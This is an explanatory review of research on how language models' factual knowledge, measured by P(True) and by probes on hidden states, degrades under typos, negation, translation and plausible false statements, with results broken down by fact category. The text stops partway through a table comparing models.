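# How language models' factual knowledge breaks down when inputs are perturbed, and how this differs between kinds of fact

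## True-false tests, hidden states and perturbed inputs: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until these probabilities fit a very large collection of text. Because much of that text states facts, a trained model can usually continue "The city of Surat is located in" with "India", or correctly answer whether the whole sentence is true. Researchers call this ability factual knowledge, though they don't agree on a definition.

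The ability weakens under some conditions. A model that accepts the sentence about Surat may reject the same sentence when it contains a typo or follows a page of other claims. Experimenters make controlled changes like these, called perturbations, to test whether the model's judgment of a fact changes.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of how rewording affects models' answers in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 328 phrasings of 38 relations, and even the most consistent model they tried gave matching answers to two phrasings only about 61% of the time. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, which is still a standard measure.

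Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 72 billion parameters that are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internal states. The strongest current models are closed, so findings about internal states may not apply to them.

### Why a true-false test

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) justify true-false tests in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* on the grounds that deciding correctly whether a statement is true requires accurate knowledge of the world. Guessing gets half the answers right when true and false statements are equally common. A model that does much better than that over hundreds of statements must be drawing on something it learned.

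Results from open questions such as "Where is Surat?" are harder to interpret than true-false results, although the test seems more direct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that a model's answer can vary with the phrasing of the question and the procedure for choosing tokens. Because tokens are chosen one at a time, the answer can be wrong even when the model gives the complete correct answer a higher probability. They therefore define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. True-false classification is similar in that the experimenter supplies the claim and the model only has to score it.

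The difficulty of a true-false test depends on its false statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, note that a sentence about the standard state of a chemical element has only three possible endings (solid, liquid or gas), whereas a sentence about a city's country has many. They also object that a model can judge only facts that appeared in its training data. If an obscure town was missing from a small model's training data, a wrong verdict about that town shows a gap in the model's knowledge and can't be used to measure how stable its other knowledge is.

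### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model "Is it true that the city of Surat is located in India?" and check whether it gives "True" a higher probability than the alternative. P(True) uses the probability itself instead of just checking which answer is more likely. In the version that Haller and colleagues use, the prompt starts with six solved examples to make the format clear. Next come the statement, the question whether it is "(A) correct" or "(B) incorrect", and the unfinished line "The statement is (", after which the next token should be A or B.

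The model always gives some probability to other tokens as well, so the experimenter rescales:

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

Other experiments use different question formats. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, ask the model whether an answer is medically correct and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, offer three options (true, false, neither) and count the last two together as "not true". The format can affect the result. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest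 model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely. Some wrong answers therefore come from the format of the question, which is one reason to look inside the model as well.

### Hidden states and probes

A model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as its input. Each list is called a hidden state, or internal representation. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers and so produces 32 successive hidden states per token. In models of this type, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so experimenters usually take the hidden state of the last token, which is the first that can reflect the whole statement.

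A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's hidden state to predict whether a statement is true. To build one, the experimenter runs labelled statements through the model, records the hidden states, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If we picture every hidden state as a point in space, a linear probe uses a flat boundary to classify statements as true or false, while a non-linear probe can use a curved one. Haller and colleagues use both kinds. Their non-linear probe, designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, is a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Haller and colleagues divide the statements into six parts, train on five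 and test on the sixth, repeat this until they have tested on every part, and report the layer of the language model that works best.

A successful probe shows that one can predict truth from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information when it answers. A probe can also learn a feature that only correlates with truth in the training statements, such as the way an exam writer words wrong answers.

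### Accuracy and AUC

P(True) and probes both give each statement a score. Accuracy is the share of statements classified correctly when those scoring above a threshold, usually 0.5, are called true and the rest false. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe's AUC also measures separability, meaning how well the hidden states let the probe tell true statements from false ones.

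AUC can be perfect while accuracy is no better than chance. Suppose that two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.6. In all four pairings of a true statement with a false one, the true one scores higher, so AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, all four statements are classified as true, two of them wrongly, so accuracy is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 brings accuracy to 100%, with the scores unchanged.

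Milder versions of this occur in real data. Servedio and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on sentences that a language model had written itself. Their probe on the final layer reached an AUC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.64. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when they chose the threshold on a separate set of sentences. The chosen thresholds averaged about 0.89, far from the usual 0.5.

The difference matters for work on perturbations because a change of style may push all of the scores up or down together. Accuracy then drops, although the order of the statements, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. Mishra and colleagues rewrote medical exam questions in four styles and found that, for one model, the best threshold for the same kind of probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. If an experiment reports only accuracy at 0.5, readers cannot tell whether the scores have shifted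 or the ability to separate true from false has been lost.

AUC can also be used to compare the methods. Mishra and colleagues' linear probes reached an average AUC of 0.775 on the original textbook-style questions, across four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. A non-linear probe added only 0.037 on average, mostly within the margin of error. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, about chance level, which confirms that the real probes had picked up something connected with correctness. Averaged over all four styles, the linear probe beat P(True) by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models and by almost nothing on the two larger ones. But the tests were small. With 200 test statements, an AUC of 0.80 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.86, so a gap of a few hundredths between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference.

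### Perplexity

Some perturbed sentences are much stranger than others, and experimenters want a common scale for strangeness. Perplexity provides one. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all N tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the ones before it. Take a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125. Their natural logarithms are −0.693 and −2.079, the average is −1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. The model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A text that the model predicts perfectly has perplexity 1.

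Experimenters use perplexity to estimate how much a sentence differs from a model's training data, because developers seldom publish that data. Haller and colleagues tested this estimate on OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, by counting how often six-token sequences from each version of a dataset occur in that text. Versions whose sequences were more common there had lower perplexity. The correlation was −0.69, a fair match that leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Their main finding, that separability falls as perplexity rises, also held when they used the sequence counts instead of perplexity.

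Inputs can have high perplexity without causing AUC to collapse. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the clinical-note and colloquial versions had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions, but the average loss of AUC across the three rewritten styles was only about 0.1.

### Four kinds of perturbation

Perturbations differ in what they change. The sentence about Surat, from the city statements of Dies and colleagues, can illustrate each kind.

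| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The surface of the statement | "The ctiy of Surat is locatd in India." |
| Its content | The false version to reject becomes "Surat is located in Pakistan" instead of "Surat is located in the Dominican Republic." |
| The surrounding context | Claims about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", come before the question. |
| The way the answer is sampled | The question stays the same, but the model picks its answer with more randomness. |

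Surface changes include misspelling, rewording, a new format and translation. They preserve meaning, so the correct verdict stays the same, and if the model's verdict changes, one of its two verdicts is wrong. Negation changes the meaning, even though it looks like a surface change. "Surat is not located in India" is false, so the experimenter has to reverse the original statement's label.

Changing the content of a statement changes the claim the model has to judge. Pakistan, which borders India, is a far more plausible answer than the Dominican Republic. A drop in accuracy may therefore reflect a harder test rather than any loss of knowledge.

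Changing the context does not change the statement itself. In the prompting experiments of Dies and colleagues, a hundred other statements precede the question, some about places in fiction and others about places the researchers invented. None of these is relevant to where Surat is, so a model that stops calling the statement about Surat true has made an error.

Researchers can test changes in sampling only when the model writes out an answer. The usual control is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives "India" 0.8 and "Pakistan" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 these become 0.67 and 0.33, and near temperature 0 the model almost always outputs "India". Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From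 Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, start from questions that a model answers correctly at temperature 0, raise the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 2.0, and draw ten answers at each step. A fact's "breaking temperature" is the first at which accuracy drops below half.

They combine it with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. On their scale, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when ten tokens are equally likely. The example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 0.22. A high enough temperature will flatten any set of probabilities, so the breaking temperature is best read as a measure of how much more probable the right answer was than the alternatives.

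### Brittle performance and brittle knowledge

When a perturbation makes a model go wrong, there are two broad explanations. In the first, which Haller and colleagues call brittle performance, the model still has the knowledge but fails to use it. In the second, brittle knowledge, the internal representation degrades, so the hidden states no longer distinguish true statements from false ones. Brittle performance calls for better prompts or further training in using what the model has already learned. Brittle knowledge would point to a fault in how the model learned the fact.

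There is good evidence that models can hold facts they do not produce. Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled a thousand answers to each. A linear probe on the hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the model's output. The average relative improvement was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of its thousand attempts. The probe did, however, have the advantage of being trained on about 2,000 labelled questions.

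*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without examining hidden states, so it can include closed models. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this standard GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet they fail to recall 25–33% of them unless they first work through intermediate steps. Part of that gap arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it correctly answers all four questions about the fact, two of them in the reverse direction. Even so, a large share of the errors cannot be due to missing facts.

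A correct answer is weak evidence that the representation behind it is stable. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden state just before the model begins its answer across different ways of asking for the same fact. Among facts that a model got right in the original wording, some had hidden states that moved much further than others.

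### Old probes and new probes

Probes seem able to decide between the two explanations, but only if the experimenter chooses the probe carefully. The experimenter can train a probe on clean statements and test it on perturbed ones, or train a new probe on perturbed statements and test it on other perturbed statements.

We can picture each hidden state as a point on a sheet of paper. True clean statements lie on the right and false ones on the left, so a probe trained on them learns a vertical boundary. If true misspelled statements lie at the top and false ones at the bottom, that probe does no better than chance on them, with an AUC around 0.5. A new probe trained on the misspelled statements learns the horizontal boundary and separates them perfectly, because the hidden states still distinguish true from false, but along a different direction.

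In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one of the better probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.63 on short answers when the training and test data came from the same source, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset still did well, which suggests that the information was still present but its relation to the hidden states differed between datasets.

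*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one type of lying got an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranked false statements above true ones, so the hidden states must have carried some information about truth. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on each of them.

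For this reason, Haller and colleagues train and test their probes on perturbed text. Earlier work had found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained a new non-linear probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals, and they attributed the earlier failure to the old probe.

If a new probe also fails, brittle knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation, but not a certain one. A typing error in a city's name may make it impossible to tell which city the sentence is about. Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the perturbed ones, so a new probe could miss information that had become easier to find in a different layer.

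## Cities, companies, animals and elements: accuracy when false statements become plausible

Many experiments on true-false classification use the True-False dataset, which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The dataset contains 6,084 English sentences in six categories, about half of them true.

For five of the categories, Azaria and Mitchell started from a table with a row for each item and a column for each property. The row for hydrogen gives its atomic number (1), symbol (H), standard state (gas), group (nonmetal) and a distinguishing fact (the most abundant element in the universe). They made true statements by putting one of these values into a sentence template, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1." They made false ones by using the value from another randomly chosen row, such as 34, and drew again if the two values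 matched. They had no such table for scientific facts, so they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 statements that at least one checker questioned.

Azaria and Mitchell used the dataset to test the small three-layer probe that Haller and colleagues later adopted. They trained it on hidden states from five categories and tested it on the sixth, so a good score could not come from patterns specific to the test category. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same sentences and the same two models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, but trained 20 probes per layer instead of three. The table gives the probes' accuracies for the layer that worked best on average in each model.

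| Category | Sentences | Source | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | SimpleMaps | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Inventions | 876 | Wikipedia's list of inventors | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Chemical elements | 930 | PubChem's periodic table | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Animals | 1,008 | National Geographic Kids | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Companies | 1,200 | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
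| Scientific facts | 612 | ChatGPT, with human checks | 0.81 | 0.67 |

All of these figures are within 1.5 percentage points of the originals, but the order of the categories depends on the layer. In the last layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy for companies was 0.65, the lowest of the six, while accuracy for elements was within a percentage point of its layer 16 value.

Asking the model directly worked much less well. Azaria and Mitchell tried this only with OPT-6.7B, which was right at most 52% of the time when the prompt contained no examples. They then put three or five labelled statements from the same category before the question and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", correcting for the model's general preference for "true". Accuracy still averaged about 54%. Another method compared how probable the statement was after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". It averaged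 56%, and only companies scored well above that, at 69%.

These near-chance results reflect OPT-6.7B more than the general method of asking a model whether a statement is true. When Haller and colleagues gave the unaltered statements to Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) reached an AUC of at least 0.96.

### Replacing random falsehoods with plausible ones

Random substitution often produces sentences that nobody would write. Servedio and colleagues give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) contains another, which credits Narinder Singh Kapany, a pioneer of fibre optics, with inventing "the programming language (theoretical)". A probe might reject such sentences because they are odd, not because they are false. Language models' own factual errors are usually more believable.

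Servedio and colleagues therefore built a new version of the dataset for each model, using false statements that the model itself rated as likely. For every true statement, they took these steps:

1. They collected all the other values of the same property and put each into the template, which gave them a list of false candidates.
2. They used the model to compute the perplexity of each candidate and of the true statement.
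3. They discarded the fact unless the true statement was among the 10% of sentences on the list with the lowest perplexity. They assumed that a high perplexity meant the model did not know the fact.
4. They kept only those false candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true statement.
5. They drew one of the remaining candidates at random, from a shortlist of at most ten, with slightly better odds for those with lower perplexity.

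Suppose that "Surat is a city in India" has a perplexity of 20, and that replacing India with Pakistan, Nepal or the Dominican Republic gives 19, 21 or 40 respectively (the numbers are invented). The limit is 1.1 × 20 = 22, so only Pakistan and Nepal remain. The procedure then rescales each perplexity to a value x, which is 0 for the lowest perplexity on the full list and 1 for the highest. Each remaining candidate gets a weight of exp(−x). If the full list runs from 19 to 60, Pakistan has x = 0 and a weight of 1, while Nepal has x = 2/41, or about 0.05, and a weight of about 0.95. Their chances of selection are about 51% and 49%.

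In the original dataset, a false statement about tantalum (Ta) gave its symbol as Cs. The new false statement for Llama 2 7B gives Tm. The crocodile's false habitat changed from "various", which is ungrammatical in the template, to "grassland/savanna". In the new sets, the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so picking the more probable sentence could not separate true from false.

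The procedure also removed most of the facts. For Llama 2 7B, the animal sentences fell from 1,008 to 116 and the element sentences from 930 to 118. Step 3 removes facts that the model does not seem to have learned. Step 4 may remove some that it has learned very well, because it has no false candidate to draw if all of them are much less probable than the truth. The new sets therefore favour facts for which the model gives the true and false versions similar probabilities. They contain no scientific facts, because those did not come from a table.

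### How far accuracy fell in each category

Servedio and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on the new statements: an old probe trained on the original dataset with its random falsehoods, and a new probe trained on the plausible falsehoods. They left the category under test out of the training data for both. The changes below are between the old probe's accuracy on the original statements and its accuracy on the new ones, in percentage points calculated before rounding.

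| Category | New sentences (Llama 2 / OPT) | Llama 2 7B, old probe | Change | Llama 2 7B, new probe | OPT-6.7B, old probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 / 756 | 0.89 | −2 | 0.93 | 0.73 | −8 |
| Inventions | 336 / 202 | 0.79 | −10 | 0.80 | 0.62 | −10 |
| Elements | 118 / 220 | 0.68 | −2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Animals | 116 / 114 | 0.58 | −20 | 0.63 | 0.51 | −11 |
| Companies | 326 / 310 | 0.78 | −9 | 0.83 | 0.75 | −7 |

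In both models, accuracy fell most on animals and hardly changed on elements. The models differed on cities, where accuracy fell 2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8 points for OPT-6.7B.

Some of these figures are imprecise because the test sets are small. With 116 animal sentences, an accuracy of 0.58 has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A 20-point fall is too large to explain by chance, but the real fall could be between about 11 and 30 points. For elements in Llama 2 7B, the data are consistent with anything from no fall to a fall of about 10 points. The falls for companies and inventions have margins of about 5 points.

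The comparison for cities is also imperfect because the two sets contain different kinds of statement. The original category included statements such as "Rome is the name of a country", which have only two possible endings. Servedio and colleagues left these out of the new set because they might be too easy, and kept only statements that place a city in a country. If the probe was more accurate on the omitted statements than on the rest, they raised the original score, and plausible falsehoods lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. The drop was more than 2 points if the probe was less accurate on them.

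Servedio and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC for the new statements, so part of the fall may also come from a shift in the probe's scores. Both the true and the false sentences in the new sets have lower perplexity than those in the original, so a probe that scores ordinary-sounding sentences higher would call too many of them true.

Such a shift cannot explain the old probe's accuracy of 0.38 on animals in layer 16 of OPT-6.7B, though. Classifying every sentence as true would have given 0.50, because half of them are true. To score lower, the probe must have accepted more false sentences than true ones. It had probably learned, at least in part, to detect how plausible a sentence sounds.

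For Llama 2 7B, the new probe raised accuracy by about 5 points on animals and companies and 4 on cities, but it barely helped on inventions and did slightly worse on elements. Even with the new probe, accuracy on animals was about 16 points below the original figure. However, the new probe was trained on far less data. For the animal test, it was trained on about 1,450 sentences, compared with about 5,000 for the old one.

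It may also have depended partly on a pattern unrelated to truth. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave lower perplexity to certain values whatever the subject of the sentence. Some countries could therefore appear more often in the false statements than in the true ones. Since both the city and the company statements name countries, a probe that learned this pattern in one category could apply it to the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, avoided the problem in their city dataset by drawing each false country in proportion to how often it occurred in the true statements. Azaria and Mitchell's random choice of rows had much the same effect.

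### Why the categories differ

Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the original differences reflect the training data, which they suppose contain a lot about cities and companies and less about chemical elements and the rarer animals. Results from a larger model partly fit this explanation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained similar probes on LLaMA 30B, which has 33 billion parameters. In one late layer, accuracy was lowest for animals, at 0.73, but slightly higher for elements (0.79) than for companies (0.77), so elements are not always the hardest category. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each category and also trained on a dataset of capital cities, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those for Llama 2 7B.

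Accuracy for elements stayed at about 0.68 in Llama 2 7B after the filter removed unknown facts, though it should have risen if ignorance were the whole explanation. But the new false statements were also harder, and the filter was crude because, as Servedio and colleagues acknowledge, models often give similar perplexity to sentences they have and haven't seen in training.

The number of possible answers also affects how much more plausible a false statement can be made, but it doesn't predict how far accuracy falls. When a property has few values, as the standard state of an element does, a random falsehood is already about as plausible as any other. A property with many values leaves more room to find a more plausible falsehood. Yet the city statements can use any country on the list, and Llama 2 7B lost only 2 points on them. It seems to distinguish India from Pakistan nearly as well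 as it distinguishes India from the Dominican Republic.

The absurdity of the random false statements is a better guide to how much accuracy changes. The original animal sentences include a whale with a tubular snout that digs for termites, and a hyena that lives in fresh water. A model can recognise these as wrong from a rough idea of the animal, but once the false description fits a similar animal, it needs the particular fact. For elements, even the original false statements require specific knowledge to reject, such as 34 as the atomic number of hydrogen or Cs as the symbol of tantalum. This would explain why accuracy for elements started low and barely changed.

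Some evidence counts against this explanation. Azaria and Mitchell also trained their probe on hidden states from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and its accuracy on the original statements averaged only 0.54. If the random falsehoods were absurd enough to be easily detected, the probe should have done better. But perhaps only a larger model represents the fact that zebras don't fly in a way that carries over from one category to another.

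Some of the plausible statements labeled false may be true. National Geographic Kids lists one habitat for each animal, but Nile crocodiles live in rivers that cross the savanna, so the new crocodile sentence is debatable. City statements rarely have this problem, because Surat, for example, is clearly not in Pakistan. Doubtful labels could therefore explain part of the 20-point fall for animals.

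Each category also mixes several templates, so its average can hide differences among them. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used narrower sets from the same dataset, each with one template: 186 statements about the symbols of elements, 164 about the classes of animals ("The giant anteater is a fish") and 406 about the countries where inventors lived. With these and similar sets on cities and Spanish vocabulary, a probe told simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Servedio and colleagues do not break down their results by template, so it isn't clear whether the fall in accuracy for animals comes from habitats, diets, ways of moving or the longer descriptions.

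### Statements that the model wrote itself

Even when the falsehoods are plausible, template sentences differ from what a model writes when it answers a question. Servedio and colleagues therefore asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection from 14 quiz websites, and sampled ten answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly about half the time, because they wanted cases where it knew something about the fact but still made mistakes. They trained the probe on answers from 13 of the websites and tested it on answers from the fourteenth.

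Accuracy averaged 0.56 to 0.59 for Llama 2 7B, depending on the layer, and 0.56 to 0.58 for OPT-6.7B. Choosing a better threshold did not really improve accuracy. In the best layer for Llama 2 7B, accuracy for individual websites ranged from 0.54 to 0.65. Accuracy was even closer to chance on statements made in the same way from two other question collections, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA.

In one example of these errors, the probe gave a score of 0.79 to the true statement that Roquefort cheese "is made from sheep's milk", but 0.85 to the false version with cow's milk. A reworded true statement, "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'", scored 0.49, just low enough to count as false.

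Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, so they tested facts it did not reliably get right. These results therefore don't show that probes fail on most of what a model writes. It would be surprising if the hidden states clearly distinguished true from false on these questions and the model's answers did not reflect this at all, although Gekhman and colleagues found that this sometimes happens.

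An experiment in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why believable errors are hard to detect. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about 12,300 incomplete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". To test whether a wrong answer depended on the sentence's subject, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. "Chicago" is an error of this kind, because Obama's name often occurs near that city's. For a little-known person such as Brenda Johnston, the model might answer "Portland" without drawing on anything it had learned about her.

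For Llama 3 8B, error-detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it may do whether its answer is right or wrong.

Part of the difference may reflect how well known the subjects are. Among the least-read subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most-read. A detector could therefore do well on unassociated errors by recognising obscure names. This would not help it detect associated errors, which, like correct answers, mostly concern well-known subjects. The false statements that Servedio and colleagues selected by perplexity probably resemble associated errors, since they too combine a subject with a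 value to which the model assigns a high probability. However, nobody has tested the two sets together.

### Changes of wording

The drops in the table above all come from changing what the false statements claim. For changes in wording, the only figures by category on this dataset concern negation, which reverses the truth of a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" or its equivalent into the statements about scientific facts and companies, then tested probes trained on neither the tested category nor any negated statements. In one late layer of LLaMA 30B, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.37 for scientific facts and from 0.77 to 0.46 for companies. When they added the tested category's original statements and the other category's negated statements to the training data, accuracy rose to 0.57 for scientific facts and 0.63 for companies.

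Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation based on two directions in the hidden states they studied. One direction separates true from false in all statements, and the other does so in ordinary statements but is reversed for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns a mixture of the two, so it makes errors on negated statements. The larger fall for scientific facts is therefore weak evidence of how stable the model's scientific knowledge is.

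No published study appears to report how much typos or rewording lower accuracy in each of the six categories. Azaria and Mitchell give a single example, in which misspelling "Durant" as "Duarnt" lowered their probe's score for "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" from 0.99 to 0.71. Haller and colleagues added typos to the whole dataset and translated it, but they pooled the six categories for training and testing and reported one result for all of them.

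## Typos, stray punctuation, odd word order and translation

Haller and colleagues changed how the text looked while keeping the claims the same, to test whether a model still separates true from false statements as the wording becomes less like its training data. They tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and trained more than 2,000 probes. Besides the True-False dataset, they used three collections of multiple-choice questions, pairing each question with one of its candidate answers to give the model a claim to judge. OpenBookQA contains science questions that often need some reasoning. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. MMLU has exam questions in 57 school and professional subjects, and the main comparison used 11 of them.

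### From perturbed sentences to a slope

The table applies each of their perturbations to the sentence "The city of Surat is located in India."

| Perturbation | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | Change, delete or insert 1 to 5 characters at random positions | The ciy of Surat is locxted in India. |
| Punctuation | Insert a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | The c,ity o;f Sur!at is? loca:ted i.n Ind-ia. |
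| "Yoda" word order | Rearrange the clauses in the manner of the *Star Wars* character | Located in India, the city of Surat is. |
| Negation | Insert "not" or its equivalent and reverse the label | The city of Surat is not located in India. |
| Translation | Translate into French or Spanish by machine | La ville de Surat est située en Inde. |

The same typo setting can disrupt a short text more than a long one. Five typos may garble most of the words in a short sentence but make little difference to a long exam question. The number of stray punctuation marks, by contrast, grows with the length of the text.

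For each version of a dataset, Haller and colleagues computed the average perplexity of its statements under the model they were testing. They trained new probes on the perturbed statements and recorded the AUC on other statements perturbed in the same way. P(True) needs no training, so they simply asked the model about the perturbed statements. Each version then gives one point on a graph, with its perplexity x on the horizontal axis and its AUC y on the vertical axis. The degradation slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits these points:

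slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all versions. Suppose that three versions have perplexities of 20, 40 and 60 and AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The numerator is −4, the denominator is 800, and the slope is −0.005, so AUC falls by 0.005 for each extra unit of perplexity. A flat line would mean that strange wording does no harm. The published slopes are standardised, which means that they use a rescaled unit instead of raw perplexity and AUC.

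The method uses perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. The correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and the sequence counts in OLMo's training text comes from only 12 versions of the True-False dataset. Haller and colleagues also fitted lines to OLMo 7B Instruct's AUC using the logarithm of the average sequence count instead of perplexity. The slopes were 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for P(True), positive because a higher count means more familiar text. The researchers describe this decline as more pronounced than the one measured by perplexity, but they compare it with the perplexity slopes given for Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo 7B Instruct's own perplexity slopes are −1.37 and −0.54, so its decline is shallower when measured by counts. AUC still falls on either measure as text becomes less familiar.

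### Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets

On the original True-False statements, both probes and P(True) reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On all four datasets, AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes with their standard errors.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.64 ± 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 ± 0.15 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −1.25 ± 0.51 |
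| OpenBookQA | −0.87 ± 0.25 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −0.78 ± 0.23 |
| MMLU | −1.89 ± 0.51 | −1.76 ± 0.56 | −1.95 ± 0.61 |

These figures come from the appendix to Haller and colleagues' paper. The main text appears to swap the slopes of the linear and non-linear probes for True-False, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error. P(True) has a steeper slope than either probe on both True-False and TruthfulQA, although the TruthfulQA estimate is very imprecise. The paper shows the AUC of each perturbed version only in graphs, so the slopes are its most exact measure of how far separability fell.

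Haller and colleagues also tested whether facts the model answers correctly are more stable. They kept only the MMLU questions Llama 3.1 8B got right in the standard multiple-choice test. AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast. The slope was −0.67 for both the non-linear probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 respectively for all questions. This may be partly because a higher starting AUC has further to fall.

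The slopes for all questions in this comparison are only 30% as steep as the MMLU slopes in the table, even though the model and methods are the same. The two analyses may have covered different subjects, but it would be a coincidence if that produced the same ratio for both methods. It seems more likely that Haller and colleagues scaled the slopes differently.

### Comparing models by their slopes

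The slopes vary a lot between models, as these figures for the True-False dataset show.

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
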